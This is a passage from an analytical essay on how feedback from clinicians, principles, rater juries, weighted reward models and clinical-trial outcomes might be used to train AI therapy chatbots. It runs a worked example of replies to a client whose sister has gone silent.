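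Correcting a draft is quicker. To fix V, the supervisor could keep the opening about how painful it is to reach out, delete the sentence about a sister who makes no effort, and add a question. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to train a model on one such edit. The model can imitate the corrected text. It can also learn to prefer the corrected text to the draft, which is safer if the editor improved the draft but left it mediocre. The amount of change can also serve as a penalty, on the assumption that worse drafts need more editing. That assumption is weak in therapy, because the most harmful part of a reply can be a single sentence, as in V, and a fussy editor might change every line of a good one.

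An edit can also contain facts that the model could not have gotten from its input. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied notes that an AI system had drafted from doctors' conversations with patients. They estimate that in more than 45% of the edited notes, the doctor added something the model's input did not support, such as a recent test result.

Real edits of this kind are not public, so the researchers built an imitation set by having a language model turn drafts of hospital summaries into something close to what the clinicians had written. Models trained on the raw edits covered more of what clinicians consider important but also made more things up. The accuracy of one model's summaries fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale from 1 to 5. When the researchers undid the edits that had no basis in the patient's records before training, the models kept much of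 the improvement and mostly stayed accurate.

The same thing could easily happen with the sister message. Suppose the supervisor knows the client and changes V to "she may still be recovering from her operation". The edit is correct and kind, but a model trained on many edits like it, without the facts behind them, would learn to make up illnesses to explain a relative's silence.

A model trained on a supervisor's edits also learns the supervisor's style. If the supervisor ends every reply with a question, the model will too, even when the client has asked to be left alone. Jeong and colleagues tried to remove edits that reflected only personal preference, but three nurse practitioners agreed unanimously on which edits those were in only 16 of 25 cases. The automatic sorter matched their majority view in 13. In a clinical note, a personal preference might be for bullet points, but in a reply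 to a distressed client, a clinician's style would be even harder to separate from their clinical approach.

Doctors can also tell a model how to change a draft and leave the rewriting to it, but the model may not make the change they intended. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye specialists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing a draft or giving instructions. Instructions took less effort than direct editing but introduced errors. Much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice and local patients' expectations.

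### From comments to principles

A comment on V improves one reply, but turning it into a principle could improve thousands. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Wedin and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for doing this. A user trying out a chatbot praises, criticises or rewrites one of its replies, and a language model turns this feedback into a general rule and adds it to the chatbot's instructions. In a study with 14 participants, people found this easier than writing the rules themselves.

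*Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to counselling. It lets experienced counsellors create simulated clients for trainees to practise on. A counsellor talks to the simulated client and objects when it behaves unrealistically, such as when it opens up too readily, and the system turns the objection into a rule. GPT-4 often failed to follow the rules, so the researchers added a step that checks each message against them and rewrites it if necessary. Counsellors can judge these rules about how a client talks by comparing them with clients they have met, but rules for how a therapist should answer are more open to dispute.

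The supervisor's comment on V could become any of several rules:

| Rule | Client whose sister never calls | Client whose sister has bullied them for twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Do not support cutting off a sibling over missed calls | Excludes V | Gives no guidance |
| Ask about the history before supporting a decision to end a relationship | Excludes V | Sensible, unless the client has already explained |
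| Never take sides in a family conflict | Excludes V | Excludes support that the client may need |

All three rules fit the comment, so we cannot tell from it which of them the supervisor would accept. Somebody has to decide how far to generalise, and that decision matters most for clients the supervisor was not thinking about.

Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers published in 2022, uses such rules to train models. Ye and Benton describe it as using language models to produce examples and preferences from a list of human-written principles. To produce examples, the model criticises its own reply using a principle and rewrites it, and developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten version. To produce preferences, a model compares two replies and picks the one that fits the principle better. Developers then train a reward model on those choices, as they would on raters'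 choices. *Bridging the Gap* reports that feedback from a model made replies less harmful without making them less helpful.

A model given the second rule in the table would criticise V for supporting the break too soon and add a question. It would then prefer Q, or something like it, to V in thousands of similar comparisons. The method still produces a score, which comes from a reward model. People write one short text instead of making thousands of separate judgements, but that text is as open to dispute as a rubric.

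That text can lose a lot of what the expert knows. Ye and Benton also tried condensing their expert's feedback into general written guidance for the reward model. For short stories, this recovered at most 35% of the possible improvement, compared with about 80% when the reward model trained on the comments directly. For planning research experiments, the written guidance did no better than a simple grading instruction. Direct training had an advantage in this comparison because it used thousands of comments, while each set of guidance drew on ten graded examples. But revising the guidance after further feedback hardly helped, which suggests that a shortage of examples was not the only problem.

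Adding the reason for a rule can help a model handle cases that the rule's author did not foresee. For example, "Ask about the history first, because people who decide while they are upset may regret it" gives a model grounds to treat a client differently if the client left an abusive sister ten years ago and is at peace with it. But the reason also gives the model more freedom to decide that a rule does not apply, and a developer will find it harder to check whether the model decided well.

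A collection of decided cases removes the need to choose one level of generality. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes this, drawing on how lawyers reason from precedent. The process starts with real questions people might ask an AI system. Experts identify which features of a question matter, a language model generates variations on those features, and members of the public judge what the system should do in each variation. For the sister message, one case might describe a sister who has merely gone quiet and another a sister who has been cruel for years, with different replies marked as right. When a new client writes that their sister borrowed money and vanished, the model has to match the message to the closer case, and clinicians who disagree about the client may well disagree about which case that is.

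### Comments from client, counsellor and supervisor

*Ψ-ARENA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed test of written feedback in counselling. Eight language models each counselled 100 simulated clients for 25 rounds of conversation. After each session, GPT-4o filled in three questionnaires, one each as the client, a supervisor and the counsellor. It then wrote comments on the weak replies, drawing on a textbook that covers 11 major approaches to therapy, and the model being tested used those comments to rewrite its replies.

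Both models passed the client's questionnaire more often than the supervisor's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the pass mark in 72% of sessions on the client's and 47% on the supervisor's, and GPT-4o did so in 64% and 30%. This fits the finding that people seeking help like replies that trained observers fault, but part of the gap may exist because the supervisor's questionnaire is harder to pass.

The paper's headline improvement of "up to 141%" comes from one model, GLM-4-Plus. The share of its sessions that passed all three questionnaires rose from 39% to 94% after it rewrote its replies. Across models, most of the gains were on the supervisor's and counsellor's questionnaires.

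This is weak evidence that written feedback improves counselling. GPT-4o played the clients, wrote the comments and graded the results, so the models may mainly have shifted towards responses that GPT-4o scores highly. Nobody retrained the models, so the gains do not show that a model would do better with the next client. Zhu and colleagues compared the grades with the views of two psychology graduates and found similar rankings of four models. But in a pilot study the graduates' absolute scores had fluctuated too much to use, so the graduates ranked 30 conversations instead. They discussed each one until they agreed, which removed the disagreement that written comments would need to handle.

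### Do words avoid the disagreement?

Comments have an advantage over scores when clinicians disagree, because they give the reasons. If one supervisor gives V a 2 and another gives it a 4, a developer can only guess why they differ. If the first also writes that "the sister may be ill" and the second that "this client needs to feel believed", the developer can see that the first is worried about a missing fact and the second has a different aim. More background about the client might settle the first supervisor's objection.

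A model still has to interpret a comment before acting on it. If the comment says to "learn more before they decide anything", the model might ask an open question about the past, as the supervisor's own alternative does, or ask whether the sister has some excuse, as Q does. Both revisions follow the comment, but a clinician who wants the client to feel believed might accept the open question and reject the other. Choosing between the revisions therefore settles part of the dispute.

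Scores often still determine which written answers are used. *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic* (2026) describes a process for building a set of mental health replies. A judge model first grades each reply from an AI system, and trained annotators rewrite the middling ones under the supervision of two clinical psychologists. The experts can improve a reply in ways no score would express, but the judge model then grades the rewritten replies, and only those it accepts enter the dataset.

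Conflicting comments cause the most trouble, since a model can't revise V in opposite directions. In *MindTailor* (2026), for example, three AI counsellors criticise each draft reply, each using a different approach. One looks for chances to reframe the client's thoughts, one for unconditional acceptance of the client, and one for practical solutions. This is close to the choice between Q, V and P. A further step condenses their criticisms into guidance with at most two priorities.

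For V, the reframing counsellor would presumably want a question about the sister's silence, the accepting counsellor would want the warmth left alone, and the practical one would want a next step. The revised reply may not be able to follow all three. Limiting the revision to two priorities keeps the reply coherent, but the instruction for choosing those priorities now determines how much each opinion counts, as the weights did in a rubric.

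## Can training keep disagreement instead of averaging it?

When clinicians want different replies for the client with the silent sister, the usual training methods merge their judgements into one signal. Whether that makes sense depends on why the developer asked for those judgements.

### What a rater's judgement is for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as voters do, so that their decision counts because of who they are, whether or not it is correct. Each role calls for different raters and a different way of handling disagreement.

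| Role | Whom to choose | What disagreement suggests | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Someone has misread the designers | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Someone is wrong | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The community is divided | Keep the percentages |
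| Authority to decide | A random, representative sample | People want different things | By a fair rule, for which majority vote is the usual starting point |

Combining answers works best for facts, because independent errors tend to cancel. If three clinicians each have a 70% chance of correctly judging whether a message hints at suicide, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 78% of the time. The gain shrinks if they all trained in the same clinic and miss the same hints.

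Developers often mix the roles. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model, to their own preferences, and they favoured raters who agreed with them. That fits the role of extending the designers' judgement. But they also told raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could not tell from this whose idea of harmlessness to apply. It would be a worse mistake to recruit clinicians from many schools of therapy for their variety and then drop those who disagree with the rest.

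For the sister message, the raters' proper role depends on the question. A clinician who reports that a reply ignores a hint of suicide gives evidence about a fact, so it makes sense to combine several clinicians' answers. The choice between V, which takes the client's side, and Q, which questions the client's interpretation, is also partly factual, since one of them may leave the client better off in a year. But it also depends on how much a relationship with a difficult sister is worth. Coyne argues that where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, developers should decide for themselves or give the decision to people with authority, rather than treat raters as evidence.

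Clinicians have a weak claim to that authority, because a panel of experts does not represent the people the replies will affect. A representative group of clients has a better claim to settle general policies, such as whether a chatbot may ever encourage someone to leave their family, but it cannot decide whether this client wants the sister back.

### Predicting each rater separately

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets developers choose openly whose judgements count. The researchers tested the method on offensive online comments, using a dataset of 107,620 comments scored from 0 to 4 by 17,280 people, with five people per comment. When they reduced the scores to "toxic" or "not toxic", raters disagreed 36% of the time.

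The method has three steps.

1. **Model every rater.** A model learns to predict how each person would score a new comment. It uses the text, the person's earlier scores and details such as age and politics, much as a film service predicts what a viewer will like.
2. **Fill the jury.** The developer describes who should sit in each of, say, 12 seats.
3. **Predict the verdict.** The system draws raters who fit the description, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result, along with how often the juries differed.

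The system can also find the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict.

The model's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one score for everybody. When 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, 14% of the verdicts changed. So the choice of raters affects the verdicts, although the experiment could not show whether the new ones were better.

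For the sister message, a developer might form a jury of four clinicians who put comfort first, four who examine beliefs early and four former clients. The system would still average their predicted scores, but the developer would have chosen the mix deliberately, could see who dissented, and could change the jury without collecting new ratings.

### Learning the spread of scores

Another option is to predict the full range of scores a reply would get. Suppose half the raters give reply V a 5 and the other half give it a 1, while everyone gives reply Q a 3. Both replies average 3, but raters disagree only about V.

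Some reward models predict an average and a spread, which assumes that scores cluster around one value. For V, such a model would predict 3 as the most likely score, although no rater gave it. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption. It starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a plausible score for the reply. Repeating the process produces a distribution of scores that can have several peaks. When the researchers checked the predictions against repeated human ratings, the peaks became more distinct as people disagreed more.

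Training still needs a single number. In their main tests the researchers used the average, which would make V and Q equal again. They also tried a cautious score that marks a reply down when its predicted scores vary widely. Subtracting one standard deviation, for example, would leave V with 1 and Q with 3. This makes sense if the low scores indicate danger, but it would also penalize replies that are excellent for some clients and wrong for others, and good therapy may contain many of those.

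A judge model can instead estimate what share of raters would prefer each reply. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes how to train one by penalising the squared difference between the estimated share and each rater's choice. The average penalty is lowest when the estimate matches the true split. If 60% of raters prefer V, an estimate of 60% has an average penalty of 0.24, while an estimate of 100% has an average penalty of 0.40.

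Gordon and colleagues object that a developer cannot tell from such a percentage who disagrees or why. A 60–40 split with all the cognitive therapists on one side means something different from a 60–40 split that divides clinicians of every approach.

### A reward model for each aim

Developers can also keep the aims apart. They train one reward model for comfort, another for safety and so on, then combine the scores with weights that anyone can inspect. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, write the goal of training in roughly this form:

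maximise the average of (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) − β × (drift from the starting model)

Each r is a reply's score on one aim, each w is that aim's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The last term is the usual penalty that keeps the model close to where it started, and β sets its strength. The researchers reach this goal with a version of direct preference optimization that uses about a third as much computation as the older method.

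Suppose the three replies to the sister message get these scores:

| Reply | Comfort | New perspective | Practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| P | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The best reply then depends on the weights:

| Weights (comfort, perspective, practical help) | V | Q | P | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | **3.4** | 2.8 | 2.6 | V |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.8 | **3.2** | 2.6 | Q |
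| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | **3.8** | P |
| Equal | 2.3 | 2.7 | **3.0** | P |

Equal weights may look neutral, but here they favour the clinician who wants practical steps.

Zhou and colleagues' method trains a separate model for each set of weights. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues aim for a single model that can follow different weights when someone uses it. A client could then ask for more comfort or more challenge. That respects the client's authority over their own life, but a client who always asks for comfort will mostly get replies like V.

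A weighted sum can also miss a good compromise. Suppose three replies are scored on two aims, and the first gets 5 and 1, the second 1 and 5, and the third 2.9 and 2.9. The third reply can't win under any weights, because one of the others always scores at least 3. *MINT* (2026) proposes selecting training examples by the aim that a reply serves worst, which removes the need for weights. By that rule P would win the sister example, since its lowest score is 2 and the others' is 1. But the choice of aims can still decide the result, since Q would win if the developer dropped practical help from the list.

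### A trial of weighted aims in psychotherapy

In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) tried the weighted method on supportive replies. They surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the past two years. Of the respondents, 62.7% rated empathy the most important of five qualities, so the researchers made it the main aim. They added safety as another aim themselves.

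In the first experiment, the researchers chose to give empathy and safety a weight of 0.5 each. They could not easily have derived the weights from the survey. Average importance ratings for the five qualities ranged only from 4.16 to 4.35 out of 5, which suggests nearly equal weights, but counting people's top choices would give empathy more than half the weight.

GPT-5 ranked five replies to each of 2,379 Reddit posts while playing characters based on people's survey answers. The people themselves did not judge the replies. For each post, the researchers combined the rankings of 50 characters by giving each reply 10, 5, 0, −5 or −10 points according to its place, which amounts to a Borda count. This averaged the clients' rankings, although the researchers kept the aims separate. Despite the word "personalized" in the title, the training does not teach the model to treat a client who values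 autonomy differently from one who values warmth.

The researchers then compared seven models on 600 new posts, with GPT-5 again playing the clients. These are three of the results:

| Training | Empathy comparisons won | Safety comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy only | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Weighted sum of empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Separate empathy and safety models, merged afterwards | 52.5% | 58.4% |

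The percentages are averages against the other six models, so 62.6% does not mean that 62.6% of replies were safe. Adding safety to the training lowered the empathy score by 16 points and raised the safety score by about 15.

A second experiment used all five qualities from the survey plus safety. This time the trained model won 52.3% of its safety comparisons and the untrained starting model won 46.8%. The researchers found no significant safety advantage and suggest that the extra aims diluted the effect of safety. They also write that safety must be a "hard constraint". A weighted sum does not provide one, because enough extra empathy can make up for lost safety. A hard constraint would reject unsafe replies before comparing the rest.

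Six licensed clinicians then compared replies from the six-aim model and the starting model on 100 posts, without knowing which model wrote which reply. They judged each pair on the six aims and on overall preference, and could call a tie. The majority favoured the trained model on all seven criteria. Beikzadeh and colleagues give the figure for empathy as 85% on their project page. For overall preference, the published results imply that the majority chose the trained model on 64 posts and the starting model on 27, and tied on nine. Clients simulated by GPT-5 had preferred the trained model 99.3% of the time.

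The clinicians agreed little with one another. Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.184 for safety and 0.048 for overall preference. Lopsided votes can lower kappa, but even allowing for that, 0.048 is barely better than chance.

Beikzadeh and colleagues argue that GPT-5 can stand in for clinicians because it matched the majority's overall preference in 70.3% of cases without a tie, while individual clinicians matched their colleagues' majority in 65.5%. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because GPT-5 chose the trained model in all of those cases, and a program that always did so would have scored the same. On safety, GPT-5 matched the majority 71.6% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the clinicians.

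The clinicians' verdict is decent evidence that the training improved a small model's replies. But they never saw the empathy-only model, so their verdict isn't evidence that weighting several aims works better than training on one. That comparison relies entirely on GPT-5.

### Asking clinicians to declare their approach

After finding that psychiatrists' scores reflected different views of good care, Jafari and colleagues recommended, among other changes, that developers measure agreement on each factor separately and average scores only where agreement is adequate. None of their own eight factors would meet that standard, but developers would at least learn which criteria to rewrite first and which need another method.

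They also propose that experts state their clinical approach before they start rating. The dataset would then record that clinicians who put comfort first gave V a 5 and those who examine beliefs gave it a 1, instead of averaging the two into a meaningless 3. The developers of a crisis line could give more weight to ratings from clinicians whose approach suits emergencies. A general-purpose chatbot's next user could be in crisis or just curious, and Jafari and colleagues regard switching approach during a conversation as an unsolved problem.

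It is unclear what clinicians should declare. Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists who differed in subspecialty and theoretical orientation, but the approaches that seemed to explain their scores emerged only in later interviews. Asking clinicians a few test questions would probably work better, such as whether a reply must always mention that it comes from an AI, or whether a first reply may question a client's belief. Developers could then check whether the answers predict the scores, because sorting clinicians by declared approach is useful only if they do.

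The third recommendation is to treat disagreement as a warning. Where experts disagree most, as on suicide and psychosis, the system should be more cautious or pass the case to a person. This is a good use of disagreement because nobody has to decide first which expert is right. However, human review can take a lot of time. A service that has 100,000 conversations a day and sends 5% of them to reviewers for ten minutes each needs more than 800 hours of review every day.

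Caution can also favour one side of the dispute. A system that stops the conversation and refers the client elsewhere may satisfy a clinician who puts safety first, but not one who worries about clients giving up. Jafari and colleagues warn that responding this way could do the most harm to people with little access to professional care.

### The choices and errors that remain

Somebody still has to fill the jury or set the weights. Coyne acknowledges that this brings back the original question of who should decide, since designers, experts or a representative public could each claim that right. Keeping disagreement in the data at least makes the choice visible, so people can argue about a specific weight, such as 0.5 for safety. But developers could also use a panel to deflect blame. Coyne warns that they may present a system as the work of experts or the public while still controlling whom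 to ask and how to count the answers.

The client also receives only one reply, however many opinions the system has stored. *DARC* (2026) describes a way to choose among candidate replies while limiting risk. When several reward models score the replies, the method first adjusts each model's scores to the same average and spread. This stops a harsh scorer from dominating, but it also removes information about how far apart each scorer rated the replies. A scorer that rates replies V, Q and P at 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9 ends up with the same adjusted scores as one that rates them at 5, 3 and 1.

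A comment filter has to either keep or remove a comment, but a chatbot that predicts clinicians will disagree over V and Q can ask the client what happened with the sister and what they hope for. Asking helps when clinicians disagree because they imagine different clients, but it helps less when they would disagree about the same client.

Getting enough data is another obstacle. The jury-learning dataset contains about 538,000 scores. Collecting that many from clinicians would cost about $2.7 million, assuming one minute per score and the $300 an hour that Beikzadeh and colleagues paid. A project with only a few clinical approaches could manage with far less, but it would still need several clinicians for each approach. Otherwise, the system would learn one person's habits as if they were the approach. Many methods that learn the spread of scores also need several people to judge the same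 replies. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) used four public datasets that met this requirement, but none is specifically about therapy.

Finally, some disagreement is error and not worth keeping. Ghafouri and colleagues propose separating the variation in ratings caused by inconsistent raters from the variation that reflects lasting differences. Suppose clinicians' scores for V have a variance of 1.5, and repeated ratings show that 0.5 comes from clinicians contradicting themselves. The remaining 1.0 would be stable disagreement.

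Stable disagreement can still contain mistakes. If one of the psychiatrists did use the harm scales backwards, a model that predicted that psychiatrist perfectly would reverse the scales too, and a jury that included that approach would count the result as principled dissent.

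## Can clients' progress over time serve as the feedback?

If clinicians disagree about whether to take the client's side against the silent sister (reply V) or question the client's interpretation (reply Q), they could wait and see which clients get better. A therapy reply is supposed to help someone, so the outcome is closer to what matters than anyone's opinion of the text. *Toward Responsible Development and Evaluation of LLMs in Psychotherapy* (Stade, Stirman and colleagues, 2024) argues that clinical effectiveness and safety should be the primary goals when developers train a model for therapy. It rejects engagement as a measure because people can use a chatbot a lot without getting better.

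Clinicians could use outcomes to settle disputes about method, but only some disputes about aims. Suppose clients who receive V end up less depressed but estranged from their sisters, while clients who receive Q stay a little more depressed but keep the relationship. The clinicians would then have to argue about which result is better.

### What a questionnaire records

Trials usually measure progress with short questionnaires that clients fill in themselves. A common one for depression is the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about symptoms such as low mood and poor sleep. Clients rate how often each symptom bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 covers anxiety in the same way, with seven questions and a maximum of 21.

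None of the nine questions is about the client's sister, so a client who has cut her off may sleep better for a month and score well. Therapy can also strain relationships or make clients dependent on it, and a depression score does not measure these side effects. The literature review in Steenstra's *AI Psychotherapy* gives estimates of how many clients have unwanted effects that range from about 3% to over 50%, depending partly on the definition.

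Even two questionnaires about the same problem can give different results. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, measured depression in the same people on two scales. Compared with no treatment, a therapy chatbot lowered PHQ-9 scores by 0.47 standard deviations. It lowered scores on the other scale by 0.25, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The trial was small, so the gap may be chance, but a developer who trained on outcomes would have to choose a scale.

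### Trials of AI therapy systems

In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. Of the 210 adults in the trial, who had clinically significant depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, 106 used the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks and 104 went on a waiting list. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list after four weeks, and by 7.9 and 4.2 points after eight weeks.

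The best estimate of Therabot's effect is therefore about 3.5 points. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) instead reports that depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average. That figure is the total change among treated participants, so it includes improvement that people on the waitlist also had.

People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so a trial like this can't separate the effect of the replies from the effect of attention and hope. Four trials from 2026 had more participants or a more demanding comparison. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) tested Mindsurf, an app with an AI conversational agent. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI platform with group therapy. Kuta and colleagues compared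 their therapy chatbot, ChatMind, with ordinary ChatGPT, and Gallagher describes a trial of Rosie, a chatbot for pregnant people and new parents.

| System | Participants | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindsurf | 1,964 Mexican women with psychological distress | Access six months later | Mental health 0.29 standard deviations better over six months |
| AI platform | 995 distressed students in Israel | Group therapy; waiting list | After 12 weeks, anxiety fell about 2.2 points more than in either group, and depression 2.0 points more than on the waiting list |
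| ChatMind | 147 adults | ChatGPT; no treatment | After three weeks, depression 0.47 standard deviations lower than with no treatment, and no significant difference from ChatGPT |
| Rosie | 400 pregnant people and new parents | A monthly children's book club | After 12 months, no difference in depression or anxiety |

The Mexican trial is the strongest evidence that such a system can help. Of the women with access, 50% had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those without. The researchers also checked whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They told a random subset the study's main hypothesis, and this did not make the effects larger.

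The Israeli result is less impressive than it sounds. The AI platform beat group therapy on anxiety by almost exactly as much as it beat the waiting list, so group therapy had no measurable effect on anxiety in this trial.

ChatGPT did well compared with ChatMind, which suggests that much of the benefit may come from things any capable chatbot offers, such as a chance to put a problem into words. But the two groups had only 44 and 60 people, too few to reliably detect a difference much smaller than half a standard deviation.

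Rosie's failure is weak evidence about AI therapy in general. The chatbot covers maternal health, and the typical participant began with a PHQ-9 score of 3, which left hardly any room to improve. The comparison group's book club also included optional contact with study staff, which may have helped that group.

Pooled results are modest. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which generative AI reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations. Under a stricter statistical method, the plausible range included zero. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias and only two had a low risk. Another meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found a larger effect on depression (0.40) and almost none on anxiety. Weak comparisons may inflate such figures.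 *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* notes that researchers often compare a highly engaging chatbot with controls as minimal as basic educational material.

All of these trials test whole systems. Mindsurf combines its conversational agent with a mood diary, guided exercises and self-assessments, and the researchers never saw the conversations, to protect privacy. They can tell that access to the app helped, but not whether the agent's replies did, let alone whether replies like Q helped more than replies like V.

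### One result for 320 replies

Training requires information about which replies helped. A client who has sixteen sessions with twenty replies in each receives 320 replies, but there is only one final result. If the client's PHQ-9 score falls by six points, the simplest rule gives every reply equal credit. Even if a reply in the third session damaged the client's relationship with their sister and one in the ninth repaired it, the rule rewards both.

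With enough clients such errors cancel out, because helpful replies turn up more often in therapies that go well. A standard formula shows how many clients "enough" might be. To compare two versions of a system, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the true difference in outcome, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power).

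| True difference (d) | Clients in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 |

Detecting a difference of 0.2 therefore takes about 390 clients in each group, or nearly 800 people to compare two versions. The 20 pooled trials found an effect of about this size for generative AI as a whole. The difference between two versions of one chatbot that vary only in how soon they question a client's beliefs would probably be smaller.

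Measuring the effect of a single reply would take an impractical number of clients. If 320 replies contributed equally to a benefit of 0.2, each would add 0.000625, and detecting that effect would take about 40 million clients in each group. Replies don't contribute equally, and one sentence in a crisis may matter more than a hundred others, but nobody knows in advance which sentence that will be.

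Developers would do better to test the system's habits. One version could question clients' interpretations from the first session, while another spends three sessions on comfort. The outcomes would reflect a difference across many replies, and the results could guide how developers write a rubric or a principle. This is a realistic use of outcomes, but it is slower than asking a clinician, who can compare dozens of pairs of replies in the time one client takes to finish a single session.

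As an alternative, Stade and colleagues suggest using language models to search records of therapy for techniques associated with good outcomes. A developer could go further and train a reward model to predict a client's outcome from the transcript, then use its predictions to score new replies. But therapists choose techniques to suit the client. If they mostly challenge clients who are already doing well, challenge will be associated with good outcomes even if it has no effect, and the reward model will score Q higher because of that association. Random assignment removes this problem but requires new clients.

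### What else changes a client

Many clients would have improved without treatment. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and some then recover whatever anyone says to them. In the Therabot trial, the waiting-list group improved 43% as much as the treated group after four weeks and 53% as much after eight. A model rewarded for each client's raw improvement would therefore be rewarded partly for changes it didn't cause. A comparison group corrects the average for this, but it can't show how a particular client would have fared with different replies.

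Other events, such as a call from the sister, can also affect a client's progress. In the Mexican trial, women with access to the app were 35% more likely to have seen a therapist in the previous month. Angelucci and colleagues calculate that the additional therapy does not explain most of the benefit, but for any one woman nobody could separate the app's contribution from the therapist's.

Progress scores can also be misleading when clients drop out. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, 39% of the therapy chatbot's users completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. If clients who leave never fill in the last questionnaire, their leaving can raise a model's score. Suppose 60 of 100 clients improve by 6 points and 40 get worse by 4, for an average improvement of 2 points. If half of those who are getting worse drop out before the end, the average among the rest rises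 to 3.5 points, although no client did any better.

It would also be a mistake to count everyone who stops as a failure. By the sixth month, only about 10% of the Mexican women with access were still using the app, yet the benefits had largely lasted. When the researchers extended some women's access from three months to six, use rose by 39% but mental health did not improve further. Many of the women who stopped may have learned what they needed. In the Rosie trial, the heaviest users had higher anxiety scores, perhaps because anxious people ask more questions.

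Finally, the results arrive late. By the time a developer has a year of follow-up results, the model that wrote the replies may no longer be in use.

### Trying worse replies on people in distress

A model can learn which replies work only by trying alternatives, some of which will be worse. This may be acceptable for V and Q. Competent clinicians disagree about them, so a researcher could randomly assign consenting clients to one or the other, as doctors do when they don't know which of two treatments is better.

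Ordinary training is much less selective. It tests whatever replies the model generates, including ones no clinician would defend, and the harm may become visible only weeks later. Developers could block replies that fail a safety check and experiment with the rest, but the check would rely on raters or judge models and so would share their errors.

Outcomes are also a poor way to detect rare disasters. Suppose one version of a chatbot leads to a serious crisis for one client in 1,000 and another version for two in 1,000. A trial with 80% power to detect that doubling would need about 23,500 clients in each group, and the extra crises would barely change the average PHQ-9 score. Waiting for such a result would be indefensible when a clinician can read a dangerous reply and reject it today.

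### Measuring after every session

Therapists already use questionnaires during treatment, partly because they often fail to notice when clients get worse. A questionnaire at each of the sixteen sessions would link each result to about 20 replies instead of 320. Developers could also base the reward on the difference between a client's score and the score expected for someone who started at the same level, which would remove part of the effect of natural recovery from the reward.

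The PHQ-9 is awkward for this because it covers two weeks, so with weekly sessions each score would partly reflect the week before the latest session. Angelucci and colleagues also sent participants a weekly WhatsApp message asking about their current mood, which they could answer quickly with a happy, neutral or sad face. In the first week, women with access to the app were 10 percentage points more likely to choose the happy face than women without it, and by weeks four to six the gap was about 20 points. These answers correlated strongly with the full questionnaires. The response rate was good, at 78%, although women with access were less likely to respond.

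So a very simple measure can detect a benefit within days, at least across nearly 2,000 people. But a shorter interval brings the measure closer to immediate approval, which teaches models to please. A client who receives V may well choose a happy face that week. Exposure therapy, in which clients confront what they fear, can make them miserable that week and still help them in the long run.

### Clients played by a language model

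Simulating clients removes most of the practical obstacles. The developer gives a language model a description of a client, including facts the client has not yet mentioned, and has it play that client in a conversation with the system being trained. At the end, the model fills in the PHQ-9 in that role, and the improvement in the score becomes the reward. The developer can also rewind the conversation to the message about the sister, continue it a hundred times from each of the replies V, Q and P (P offers practical steps), and compare the results. This largely solves the problem of credit, and no real person is harmed.

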